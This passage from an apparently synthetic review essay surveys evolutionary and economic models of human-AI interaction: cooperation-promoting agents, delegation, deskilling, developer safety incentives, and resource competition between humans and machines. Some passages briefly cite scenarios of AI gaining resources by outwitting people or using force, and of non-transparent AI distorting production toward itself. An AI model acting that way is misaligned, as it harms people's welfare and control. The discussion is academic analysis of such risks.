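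In the formula, β only affects how much people care about earnings. It does not affect how often they change, because when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, the chances of copying in the two directions always add up to one. Booker and colleagues' interpretation of low β as a slow-moving society that is wary of change therefore does not match the formula. A better reading is that unconditional help works where people imitate others without much regard to earnings. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that people often follow what others do rather than what others earn, but those experiments were about copying other people.

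With enough selective agents, cooperating is a person's best choice, so cooperation is an ESS among the people. But with agents that help everyone, a lone defector always earns more than the cooperators. Cooperation then lasts only because people keep copying the agents, and it would collapse if people gave more weight to payoffs.

People might also use different rules for imitating AI agents than for imitating other people. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), the published version of the study, reports more cooperation when people can recognise AI agents and disregard how well the agents perform. In the large-population model with 10% agents and β = 5, ignoring the agents' earnings raises cooperation from under 0.1% to about 6%. But people who recognise an AI agent seem just as likely not to imitate it at all.

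### Generous proposers and strict receivers

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same copying rule to the Ultimatum Game. A proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of 1, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. Proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1. Strict receivers reject the low offer, while lenient ones accept both. There are 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who copy only players in their own role.

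AI agents that always make fair offers do little to make human receivers strict. They give the same to strict and lenient receivers, and lenient receivers also collect the low offers that people make. AI agents that act as strict receivers are more effective, because they make low offers less profitable. Once human proposers have switched to fair offers, strict receivers earn as much as lenient ones, and human receivers can copy strictness from the AI agents. At β = 0.1, a single strict AI agent is enough to make fairness the most common outcome in the long run.

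When β is 100, so that people almost always copy small improvements, generous AI proposers fail completely. Song and colleagues report that achieving fairness then takes about 58 strict AI receivers, or about 8 selective AI proposers, which make fair offers only to receivers who would reject a low one.

Both counts look too low. With 58 strict agents and 100 lenient people, a proposer still earns more on average from a low offer (0.57) than from a fair one (0.50). In an exact solution of the model's equations, the long-run outcome changes at 76 strict receivers or 13 selective proposers. Rounding may explain the difference, because the calculation involves probabilities smaller than 10⁻²⁵⁰, close to the limits of ordinary computer arithmetic.

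Even the corrected counts have little practical meaning, because a population that starts out unfair would need an almost impossible run of luck to become fair. For fairness to spread without such luck, there must be more than 80 strict receivers, so that low offers are no longer advantageous, or more than 25 selective proposers, so that strictness becomes advantageous. Selective proposers are still much more effective, but only if they can predict what each person would accept, as Song and colleagues assume they always can.

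### When agents do enough of the work

In these two games, agents make people behave better or have no effect, but in other games they can give people a reason to do less. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2024) studies groups of six in which each member has 1 unit and can contribute 0.1. If fewer than three contribute, everyone risks losing whatever they have left. The people come from a population of 100 whose members copy each other's strategies with selection strength β = 2, and the AI agents contribute with a fixed probability p.

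Suppose a group has three people and three agents, and the risk of losing everything is 90%. If the agents never contribute, a person's contribution matters only when both of the other people contribute. It costs 0.1 and is worth 0.9 in that case, so a person gains by contributing as long as more than a third of people do. If the agents contribute 80% of the time, a person's contribution can matter only in the other 20% of cases, so a person gains by contributing only if more than 75% of people do.

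More helpful agents can therefore leave people worse off. If half of the people contribute at first and the agents never help, contributions spread and everyone ends up with 0.9. If the agents instead help 80% of the time, contributions die out and people end up with 0.82 on average. Terrucha and colleagues likewise find that, when the risk is high, groups with three agents do well if the agents rarely or nearly always contribute, and less well in between.

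With four agents and two people, the people never contribute, but this result depends on a simplification. In the payoff formula, either all the agents in a group contribute or none do, so the people's contributions never make a difference. If the four agents decided independently, each contributing with a probability of 50%, one person's contribution would be decisive at least a quarter of the time. At a 90% risk, the expected benefit of contributing would then be more than twice the amount contributed.

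Terrucha and colleagues also show that the effect of agents on a group's success depends on whether they replace people or are added to the group. When the risk is high, replacing some of a group's six people with cooperative agents generally makes success less likely. Adding agents to a group that has too few people to reach the target always helps, provided the agents sometimes contribute. An earlier version, *The art of compensation* (2022), includes a target of five contributors out of six. With that target, highly cooperative agents make people contribute more, because they make a difficult target achievable.

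A related experiment gives the model some support. According to Terrucha and colleagues, groups of three people and three agents succeeded no more often than groups of six people, but the people in the mixed groups earned more on average, which suggests that they contributed less. However, in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues report that participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people. Participants who believed this had little reason to hold back and rely on the agents, so the extra earnings may have another cause.

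### How people treat machine partners

In all three models, a person follows the same strategy toward people and AI agents, but experiments suggest that many people do not. The economist Christoph March reviewed 90 experiments with computer players in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that became *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021). March found that people act more selfishly and more rationally when computer players are present, and that people can often exploit these players.

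*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) investigated the reasons through nine experiments with participants in the United States. Each participant played once for money against either a person or an AI agent, and knew which it was. The AI agents cooperated about as often as people had in the same role. The games included Chicken, a version of Hawk-Dove in which cooperating means yielding, and Reciprocity, a new game in which the last player to move can repay or exploit a partner's kindness.

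| | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, after the partner cooperated** | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% |
| **Reciprocity, last move** | 43% | 22% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 86% | 80% |

Participants took advantage of AI agents more readily than of people when doing so raised their own earnings, and in the Reciprocity game they felt less guilty about it. Distrust does not explain this, since 83% expected the AI agent to cooperate in the Trust game and 79% expected a person to. Participants also had no special wish to beat machines. In the Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperator puts a player ahead but lowers their own earnings, the difference in how they treated AI and human partners was small and not statistically significant.

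If people can tell AI agents from humans, this is a serious problem for the idea that the agents can make people kinder to one another. A person may defect against an agent that helps everyone, at no risk, and treat other people as before. Selective agents have a better chance of changing how people treat them, because cooperating with one earns b − c and defecting earns nothing. But if a selective agent responds only to how a person treats AI agents, that person can cooperate with them and still defect against other people. For cooperation to extend to other people, the agents would have to respond to how a person treats them too, for instance by using reputations.

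The tendency to exploit machines also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 participants in Japan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a person and 42% with an AI agent. In the Trust game, 66% repaid a person's cooperation and 56% repaid an AI agent's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent felt more guilty than American participants who did the same. A model with a single rule for how people respond to AI may therefore fit one country but not another.

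*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment with 1,152 participants in which language-model agents could talk to their partners before a social dilemma. Each agent had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as people do from one another, even though they occasionally broke their promises. The cooperative agents' failure to do so is evidence against relying on agents that help everyone, although the experiment did not test whether participants later behaved better toward other people.

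Some experiments support the idea that a few fixed players can shift a group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which a few bots that acted at random helped people coordinate on a network. In another, players who always cooperated kept more selfish people cooperating in repeated games. Both experiments involved groups, whereas Karpus and colleagues studied pairs, in which exploiting the agent hurts no other participant.

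### Agents that make mistakes

The agents in these models follow their rules perfectly, but real agents can also change people's incentives by playing badly, for example in auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, such as drilling rights, the highest estimate is usually too high. If errors are spread evenly between −10 and +10, the highest of four estimates is 6 too high on average, and the highest of seven is 7.5 too high. Bidders who do not allow for this win when they have overestimated and lose money, which is known as the winner's curse.

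Language models have overbid in simulated auctions. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), where the bidders were copies of GPT-4o, the winner lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found similar overbidding by ChatGPT and DeepSeek when their estimate of an item's value was high, and found that the usual equilibrium strategy may no longer be the best reply to them. That study is about competition between humans and AI, but computer agents played the human bidders, so it shows which strategies might be profitable against language models, not how people would bid.

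The language models also overbid less severely after seeing the results of earlier auctions. Such agents do not keep a fixed rule, so a person who learned to profit from their mistakes might see that advantage shrink.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several language models under identical conditions. Both groups made similar total gains, but the language models traded more conservatively. In a model where people copy whoever earns more, similar gains would give them little reason to trade more or less like the AI agents.

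### Why the AI strategy cannot be stable or unstable

None of these models can show that an AI strategy is evolutionarily stable, because testing stability requires rival AI strategies that can spread. The modeller chooses how many agents follow each rule, and that number stays the same however badly they do. For example, with 10% always-cooperating agents and β = 5, nearly all the people defect. An agent's average payoff is then −0.8 per meeting, while a defector's is 0.2. If the agents copied more successful players as people do, they would soon defect too, and cooperation would disappear.

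*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* distinguishes how cooperation emerges among selfish agents that all learn in the same way from how best to design an agent for a world that contains different agents. Fixed-rule models address a version of the second question. They predict how people would respond if someone kept such agents running, but not whether anyone would keep them running. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the cost of the agents, and Terrucha and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out the designers, whose own interests might lead them to choose other rules.

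Han and colleagues also describe the agents in these models as highly stylised and far simpler than current AI systems. They add that the models typically treat agents as independent, whereas real ones may belong to the same company or act for the same interest group. This matters because an owner can change all its agents at once, and a forecast based on their original rule would not account for the change. Suppose that one company runs the 10 agents in the first example and that, at β = 0.1, they have led everyone to cooperate. If the company then made its agents defect against people, each agent would earn 2 instead of 1 from every meeting with a person until people adapted.

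Han and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, in which both individual agents and organisations such as companies interact. If companies in such a model could drop rules that lost money and copy ones that did well, AI strategies would be under selection, and it would make sense to ask which of them are stable.

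## Reliance on AI as a strategy that spreads among people

AI can displace human skills without any conflict between people and machines. The competing strategies may be human practices, such as doing a task unaided, using AI for help, or letting AI do the work. If people who hand their work to AI do better than those around them, others copy them and the skill becomes rarer, whatever the AI system is designed to do. In this kind of model, AI is a tool that changes people's payoffs, not a player like the fixed-rule agents in hybrid populations.

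### Help or replacement

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on anthropologist Joseph Henrich's model of cultural evolution. In each generation, everyone tries to learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. Most learners fall short of that person, but a few do better, and the next generation learns from them. Progress therefore depends on exceptional results, which are more common when results vary widely.

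The skill learners reach follows a Gumbel distribution, which represents the best of several attempts and has a long upper tail. Its peak lies α below the skill of the person they learn from, and β measures its spread. The average learner is 0.577β above the peak, and the best of N learners is on average β(0.577 + ln N) above it.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the shortfall and the spread. In their main example, people who use AI as a "complement", asking for suggestions but writing the essay themselves, have a 20% smaller shortfall and a 5% smaller spread. People who use it as a "substitute", asking it to write the essay, halve both. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and 1,000 people, skill compared with the best of the previous generation is:

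| | Average learner | Best learner, if everyone does the same |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| **Complement** | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| **Substitute** | −0.36 | +1.37 |

An individual's payoff is their skill, and people tend to copy the AI habits of those who are more skilled. Since everyone in a single population learns from the same person, a change in the mix of strategies changes the payoffs of all three strategies by the same amount. The average payoff of people who use AI as a substitute is always 0.17 higher than that of people who use it as a complement, and it exceeds that of people who use no AI by about twice as much. Substitution therefore beats both alternatives and is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, though complementary use also beats using no AI.

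The population also does worst when everyone substitutes. The best available skill then rises by 1.37 per generation, half as fast as with no AI. In simulations where 10% of people used AI at the start, the population with complement users overtook the one with substitute users after 18 generations. Each person who switches to substitution gains a little immediately, but the lost variety slows everyone's later progress.

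### How far the result depends on the numbers

Zhong and colleagues report that other learning parameters change the speed of selection but not its outcome. This holds for a wide range of values, but not all. In the example, substitution gains 0.3α over complementary use because its shortfall is smaller, and loses 0.26β because its spread is smaller. It is therefore no longer an individual's best choice once β exceeds about 1.15α, more than twice the value they use. Above that threshold, complementary use is the ESS and needs no protection.

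The finding that complementary use helps the population is much more sensitive to the assumed numbers. If complementary use reduced the spread of results by 6% instead of 5%, progress would be slower than with no AI at all. The same happens at 5% if the population is larger than about 1,700, because a large population has more chances of an exceptional result and so loses more when results become alike. Zhong and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made people's creative work more similar. This evidence supports the direction of their assumption, but it is far too imprecise to distinguish a 5% reduction from a 6% one.

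Substitution does not always harm the population. If the shortfall is more than about 7.5 times the spread, even the best of 1,000 unaided learners is less skilled than the best of the previous generation, and the skill gradually disappears. If substitution halves both the shortfall and the spread, it also halves the rate of loss. Zhong and colleagues give advanced mathematics as an example of a skill that is hard to learn and in which novices make similar mistakes.

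A more basic limitation is that AI in this model never discovers anything and only affects how well people learn from each other. Han and colleagues note that systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, have found strategies that humans had not used. If AI raised the best available skill by another 1.4 per generation when people relied on it fully, the collective disadvantage of substitution would disappear in the example. The same would happen if AI let people go through rounds of learning about twice as fast, a possibility that Zhong and colleagues mention but do not model. Human skill might still decline in either case, but progress would no longer depend on it.

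### Competition between groups

Zhong and colleagues suggest that competition between groups could protect complementary use. They divide 1,000 people into three groups. At first, nobody in one group uses AI, 10% of the second use it as a complement, and 10% of the third use it as a substitute. People learn the skill only within their own group but sometimes copy outsiders' AI habits.

In a group of 333, the best skill rises by 2.23 per generation if everyone uses AI as a complement and by 1.10 if everyone uses it as a substitute. The gap between the two groups therefore grows by more than 1 per generation, and soon becomes much larger than the 0.17 that a substitute user gains over a complement user in the same group. When members of the two groups meet, the complement user is usually more skilled, so the substitute user adopts the complement user's habit.

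Complementary use can spread this way only if the groups stay separate long enough for the gap between them to develop. In one simulation, it took over when 85% of the encounters in which people could copy a habit were restricted to their own group. Over 100 simulations, it spread reliably only when that figure was above about 90%. At lower percentages, complementary use sometimes became more common for a while before substitution displaced it.

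The paper gives inconsistent values for these simulations. In one place, both uses of AI reduce the shortfall by 20%, while complementary use reduces the spread by 40% and substitution by 50%. Complementary use would then win even without groups, because it has the same shortfall and more spread. Elsewhere, complementary use reduces the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 50%, while substitution reduces them by 30% and 75%. Substitution then has a slight individual advantage, but with the learning parameters used above, a group that avoids AI would progress more than twice as fast as one that uses it as a complement. The mechanism is plausible, but the 90% figure is not a reliable guide to how separate real groups would have to be.

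The protection also depends on how people discover substitution. In the model, people change how they use AI only by copying someone, so a group without substitute users stays free of them until a member copies an outsider. But anyone with a chatbot can try letting it do the whole job. Anyone who did would earn 0.17 more than their neighbours, and the habit would spread from inside the group, however strong the group's boundary. Schools or companies that wanted to preserve complementary use would probably need rules about AI as well as separation from each other.

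### Checking AI output

People who let AI do the work can still check it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes five strategies: working through the reasoning oneself, developing ideas together with the AI, auditing its output before using it, checking only when the stakes are high, and accepting whatever it produces. Users switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. A user who mainly wants to produce a lot may end up accepting everything, because fluent answers hide the errors that would otherwise prompt more checking.

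The paper models the choice between responsible use and full delegation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone is better off if everyone checks the AI's output, but each person saves effort by not checking, and one person's care makes little difference to a whole society. The paper models small groups instead as a coordination game, in which each person does best by following the same norm as everyone else. Suppose that two people who both disclose their AI use and sources get 4 each, two who both conceal them get 2 each, and when only one discloses, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Disclosure then spreads only if more than two-thirds of the group already practise it.

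The paper derives three possible collective equilibria from these games. In "delegation lock-in", nearly everyone delegates. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority checks or reasons independently. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions require people to document their sources and verify their results, which changes the payoffs.

The term "lock-in" comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that people may keep choosing an inferior technology because many others already use it. Here it means that careful users start delegating because they fall behind once most others have done so. The paper writes the payoff from delegating as

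U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of their results, C is the effort required, and r is the benefit from each additional person who does the same. In Arthur's version, wider use only makes a technology more attractive. In this one, quality eventually falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them.

The paper treats the outcome as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but whether it is one depends on who suffers from the errors. Let n now be the share of people who delegate. Suppose that without errors, delegating has a payoff of 5 and checking has a payoff of 4, and that errors reduce the payoff of those affected by 3n.

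| | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors hurt only people who do not check** | 5 − 3n | 4 | one-third delegate |
| **Errors hurt everyone** | 5 − 3n | 4 − 3n | everyone delegates |
| **Errors hurt only people who do not check, and matching others adds up to 4** | 5 + n | 8 − 4n | everyone delegates if more than 60% do at first; otherwise everyone checks |

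When errors hurt everyone, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4, and a campaign for more checking would have no lasting effect because delegating always yields 1 more than checking. When matching others matters, the population can become locked into delegation, in Arthur's sense, but a temporary campaign could end the lock-in if it brought the share of delegators below 60%. When careful users can protect themselves from errors and gain nothing from matching others, the population settles into a stable mix of careful users and delegators, as in stratified assurance.

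Loss of skill can leave a population stuck with everyone delegating, instead of in the stable mix. If everyone delegated for so long that the payoff from checking fell to 1.5, nobody would return to checking, because the payoff from delegating would still be 2. The paper has no data or simulations to show which case is most realistic, and the answer probably varies. A programmer whose unchecked code fails suffers many of the consequences, whereas an unchecked error in a reference work misleads many other people.

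### How developers and regulators respond

Whether users can safely stop checking AI depends on developers, who may adapt to how much their users check. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who adopt AI or avoid it, developers who make it safe or unsafe, and regulators who enforce the rules or neglect them. In the basic version, enforcement only costs regulators money, so they stop. Developers then save the cost of safety, and users adopt AI only if unsafe AI is still better than none. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only partly, because the rewards end once there is nobody left to catch. Trust can be stable if users adopt AI only when regulators have a good record, since neglectful regulators then lose the funding that comes with adoption. This requires the funding to exceed the cost of enforcement and the penalty for unsafe AI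 to exceed the cost of safety. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats the penalty as given and defines trust as checking less often. In one example, the penalty is too small to deter anyone. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one earns 3.9 from users who never check but averages only 0.39 from users who leave after one bad experience. Checking therefore keeps AI safe, but once it is safe, users save money by no longer checking, which makes unsafe AI profitable again. When checking costs little, enough users continue to do it and developers stay safe. At a higher cost, safety rises and falls in cycles, and at the highest cost tested, developers turn to unsafe AI and users stop adopting AI. Unconditional trust in safe AI is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) extends this work by having language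 models play the users, developers and regulators.

### Acting through an agent

People can also rely on AI to make choices for them when dealing with others, and experiments suggest that this sometimes helps. Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a ten-round version of the game described earlier, in which groups that miss a target risk losing whatever they have left. Each of six players started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. The group's target was 120 units, and the risk of loss if it fell short was 90%. Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five simple agents or programmed their own, and could not intervene once the game started.

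| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| **Six people** | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| **Six ready-made agents** | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| **Six agents programmed by participants** | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| **Three people and three agents** | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment, because its owner decides before seeing what anyone else does and so cannot give up in anger when another player contributes nothing. Participants chose generous agents more often, and completely selfish ones less often, than an evolutionary model had predicted. However, the samples are small, and if delegation made no difference, chance alone would give ready-made agents at least this large an advantage over people about one time in five.

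A larger experiment did not find the same advantage. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 115 groups of four with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. When players could contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in each round, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with roughly half of those that used programmed agents. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, the groups with agents contributed more, but their success rate was about the same.

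The groups with agents came close to the target on average, but many ended well above or below it. People who play for themselves can see how much is missing and adjust, whereas an agent's owner can't adjust until the game is over. Owners responded better to failure, however. In a surprise second game, owners whose groups had failed increased their contributions. Groups of people playing for themselves contributed less after a failure than after a success, although only seven such groups had failed.

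Terrucha and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differed from the earlier experiment's. With five options, a selfish player can contribute 1 instead of nothing, which may provoke the others less. The groups were also smaller, and the risk was 50% rather than 90%. At 50%, someone who contributes nothing to a failing group keeps 20 on average, the same as someone who contributes a fair share to a successful one. At 90%, the person who contributes nothing would keep only 4. Delegation may therefore help most when people would otherwise react badly to one another, and may hurt when success requires fine adjustments.

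An evolutionary model may explain the earlier success of agents. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) assume that people who play for themselves may make a mistake in any round, while those who delegate can make mistakes only when they choose or program their agent. Six people playing ten rounds make 60 decisions. If each decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a game with no mistakes is about 5%. If they each choose a ready-made agent, they make only six decisions, and the chance is 74%. If they each program an agent, they choose four settings each, or 24 in total, and the chance is 29%.

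In the model, players who never contribute spread more easily when mistakes occur, and even rare mistakes during play help them a great deal. Populations that delegate to agents are more successful than those that play for themselves if the error rate is below 16% for agents they program or 45% for ready-made ones. When people can choose whether to delegate, delegation is the more common choice up to error rates of 9% for programmed agents and 38% for ready-made ones.

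Han and colleagues call this explanation tentative. It fits the six-player experiment better than the four-player one, in which people playing for themselves were more precise than agents. The model treats people's decisions during the game mainly as chances to make mistakes, but those decisions also let them correct mistakes. The model's prediction about which agents will spread also does not match what participants said. Most of those who had used an agent in the first experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time, and those who had programmed their own agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had chosen a ready-made one.

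## Competition for resources: coexistence, exclusion or merger

The replicator equation tracks each population's share of the total, so a falling share can mean either that a population is dying out or that it is only growing more slowly than another. If 100 people live alongside 100 AI systems and the AI systems multiply to 900, the human share falls from 50% to 10% even though there are still 100 people. Whether people lose anything depends on how far the two populations need the same resources, and ecologists have a standard model for this.

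### The competition equations

The Lotka-Volterra competition equations start from the idea that a population grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, the largest number its surroundings can support. A competitor uses up part of that capacity. With H humans and A AI systems, the equations are

dH/dt = rH[1 − (H + aA)/K]

dA/dt = qA[1 − (A + bH)/L].

K and L are the carrying capacities for humans and AI systems, and r and q are their respective growth rates when both populations are very small. The competition coefficient a is how much of K one AI system uses up, and b is how much of L one human uses up.

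Suppose that the human capacity K is 100, the AI capacity L is 400, and each human uses up b = 0.5 units of AI capacity. If each AI system uses up 0.1 units of human capacity, the human population stops changing when H = 100 − 0.1A, and the AI population when A = 400 − 0.5H. Both conditions hold at about 63 humans and 368 AI systems, and the populations settle there whenever both are present at the start. If each AI system instead uses up 0.3 units, 400 AI systems use up 120 units of human capacity, more than the 100 available. Humans then die out, even if they start at 100 with only a handful of AI systems present.

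| Cost of one AI system to humans (a) | AI capacity (L) | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 63 | 368 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 21 | 789 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The growth rates do not affect any of these end points, though a faster-growing AI population reaches them sooner. In this example, humans survive if aL, the total burden of an AI population at full capacity, is less than K. AI systems could therefore each become less demanding and still displace people. If a fell by half to 0.05 while L rose from 400 to 2,000, the burden would reach 100 and humans would die out.

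When each side strongly suppresses the other, only one population survives. Which one depends on the starting numbers and can also depend on how fast each grows. This happens with a = 0.3 and b = 5, values that might arise if people restrict AI heavily. In that case, 100 humans leave no room for AI systems, and 400 AI systems leave no room for humans.

These equations are mathematically equivalent to a replicator equation with one more strategy. The three strategies here are humans, AI systems and a placeholder whose share shrinks as the total population grows. The placeholder allows an equation that tracks only shares to represent population size as well.

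Under the competitive exclusion principle, two species limited by the same single resource cannot coexist at constant numbers. The species that can survive on the lowest level of the resource eventually displaces the other. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) describes how modellers have looked for exceptions by adding time delays, seasons and differences between places to their models.

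### What the quantities could stand for

People might compete with AI systems, or with the owners of those systems, for electricity, land, income and human attention. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, expect any explosive growth that AI brings to continue only until production runs into limits such as land or energy. *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System* (2025) applies the same ecological equations to competition over income. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, groups of users compete for accurate predictions from an algorithm that learns from them. With unlimited data and computing power, one group tends to drive out the others, but stable coexistence becomes possible when either is limited.

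Ownership, law and trade greatly weaken the analogy with species. Unlike an animal, which eats what it finds, a data centre has to buy its electricity. When its demand raises the price, a power station's owner gains and a tenant who pays the bill loses, so the same AI system can have opposite effects on two people. A government can also limit AI capacity by refusing permits, which no species can do to its rival. Trade can also make the coefficient *a* negative, so that AI systems add to human capacity. If each added 0.05 units, the example would settle at 117 humans and 341 AI systems.

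Population size is also a poor measure of human welfare, since birth rates are low in many rich countries. Capacity is easier to interpret as the number of people who could live at a given standard. Total output does not measure this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the resources that AI agents absorb, and the unverified work they leave behind, as a predator on the economic surplus. In this model, measured output can rise sharply while the part available to people shrinks.

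### Machines that compete through markets

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) includes ownership and trade in its model of competition between humans and machines. In the model, both supply labour and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Each population grows when its members get more than they need to subsist and shrinks when they get less. Production also requires something in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

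Here is an example with the kind of production function that Korinek uses. Output is 10√E, where E is the total amount of labour on a fixed area of land. Each human and each machine needs 1 unit of output to subsist, and a machine does four times as much work as a human. The land can support 100 humans without machines, because 10√100 = 100, or 400 machines without humans, because 10√1,600 = 400. These are the same capacities as before. But in a competitive market, half of the output now goes to workers and half to landowners as rent. If each side divides its rent equally among its members, the steady numbers depend on who owns the land:

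| Land that humans own | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 133 | 67 |
| 50% | 93 | 218 |
| 25% | 52 | 305 |
| 10% | 22 | 361 |
| 0% | 0 | 400 |

When humans own all the land, machines raise the human population from 100 to 133. Wages then cover only a quarter of what humans need to subsist, and rent covers the rest. If humans own no land, they cannot live on their wages, so they die out. If a machine did less than twice the work of a human, however, adding any machines would reduce the largest human population the land could support.

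In the general version of the model, machine productivity keeps rising, and Korinek finds that human wages and numbers fall toward zero unless one of three conditions holds:

1. Machines have no property rights, so that all rents go to humans.
2. Machines have no use for the land, energy or other fixed resources that humans need.
3. Human labour is essential for something that machines cannot do without.

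In the example, a weaker condition than the first is enough. If humans permanently kept 10% of the land while machines became 100 times as productive as people, rising rents would support about 480 humans. People who keep some land can also farm it themselves. The danger in this model is therefore that people lose what they own. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek suggests several ways this could happen, including machines saving more patiently, outwitting people or using force. Possible remedies include a guaranteed subsistence income and property rights reserved for humans.

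Machines would not need legal rights to gain control of resources. Korinek regards high-tech corporations as forerunners of artificially intelligent agents, because they absorb resources to improve themselves while shareholders have little control. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019) counts all US investment as spending on machines, which was 18% of GDP in 2018, compared with 68% for human consumption. That figure includes houses and ordinary equipment, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI. The same presentation compares people to farm horses, which lived in symbiosis with humans for centuries until tractors replaced them. Horses owned nothing, so the comparison fits people who live on wages better than people who own property.

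Tax revenue could replace some of the lost wages. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the losers without distorting the economy, even if machines came to dominate human labour.

Owning machines protects people only if they know what the machines are doing. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study firms that use AI to produce and promote more AI. They find that machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace those that produce efficiently. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution (2023), when AI systems are not perfectly transparent, consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the only stable market equilibrium.

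### Whether trade would keep people going

A common reply is that people would still find work because of comparative advantage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that well-paid jobs might survive even if AI were better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. Suppose an AI system needs six minutes for bookkeeping that takes a person an hour. If an hour of computing is worth $200 in its best use, those six minutes cost $20, so an employer would pay a person up to $20 for the job.

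The argument depends on computing staying expensive. If an hour of it cost $2, the same person could earn at most 20 cents. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek replies that comparative advantage makes mutually beneficial exchange possible but does not guarantee terms that anyone can live on. Smith accepts an exception of this kind, in that it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI if energy can be turned into computing. The exchange might not even take place. In the model of *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), sufficiently powerful agents bring no economic benefit to weaker ones in any equilibrium.

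Mohseni asks whether people end up better off than before AI existed, which is a stricter test than survival. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. People then need only 20% of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AI does not care about people, both sides can gain from an exchange only if the AI would achieve less than 80% of its full output without human support. Once it needs no support, people can keep their 20% only if they could destroy more than 20% of its output if negotiations fail. A peaceful deal that both sides accept can therefore leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

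Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people as it becomes more capable. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case trade could continue to benefit both sides.

### When AI depends on people

A competitor that needs its rival has a reason not to displace it, or at least suffers when it does. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models online creators who compete for attention with an AI trained on their work. Each creator's share of attention equals their share of the content, and each additional piece of content costs more to make than the last. The amount of competitive content the AI makes depends on how much people make.

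Suppose ten equally efficient creators compete for attention worth 100 in total, and making x units of content costs x². Without AI, each creator makes 2.1 units. If the AI adds one unit for every human unit, it takes half of the attention, and each creator cuts back to 1.5 units, a fall of 29%. Human output does not disappear, because less human content also means less AI content. Yao and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique and that creators who adjust sensibly will reach it, as long as the AI's output responds to human content at least as strongly as the size of the audience does.

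In another version, creators can switch to AI at no cost. The least efficient creators switch first. As the AI improves, total human output falls in the simulations, while the few people who still create without it produce more on average. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, almost everyone switches. With several topics, there may be no equilibrium. In one example, two creators keep swapping roles because whoever uses AI discourages the other from producing the work that the AI learns from.

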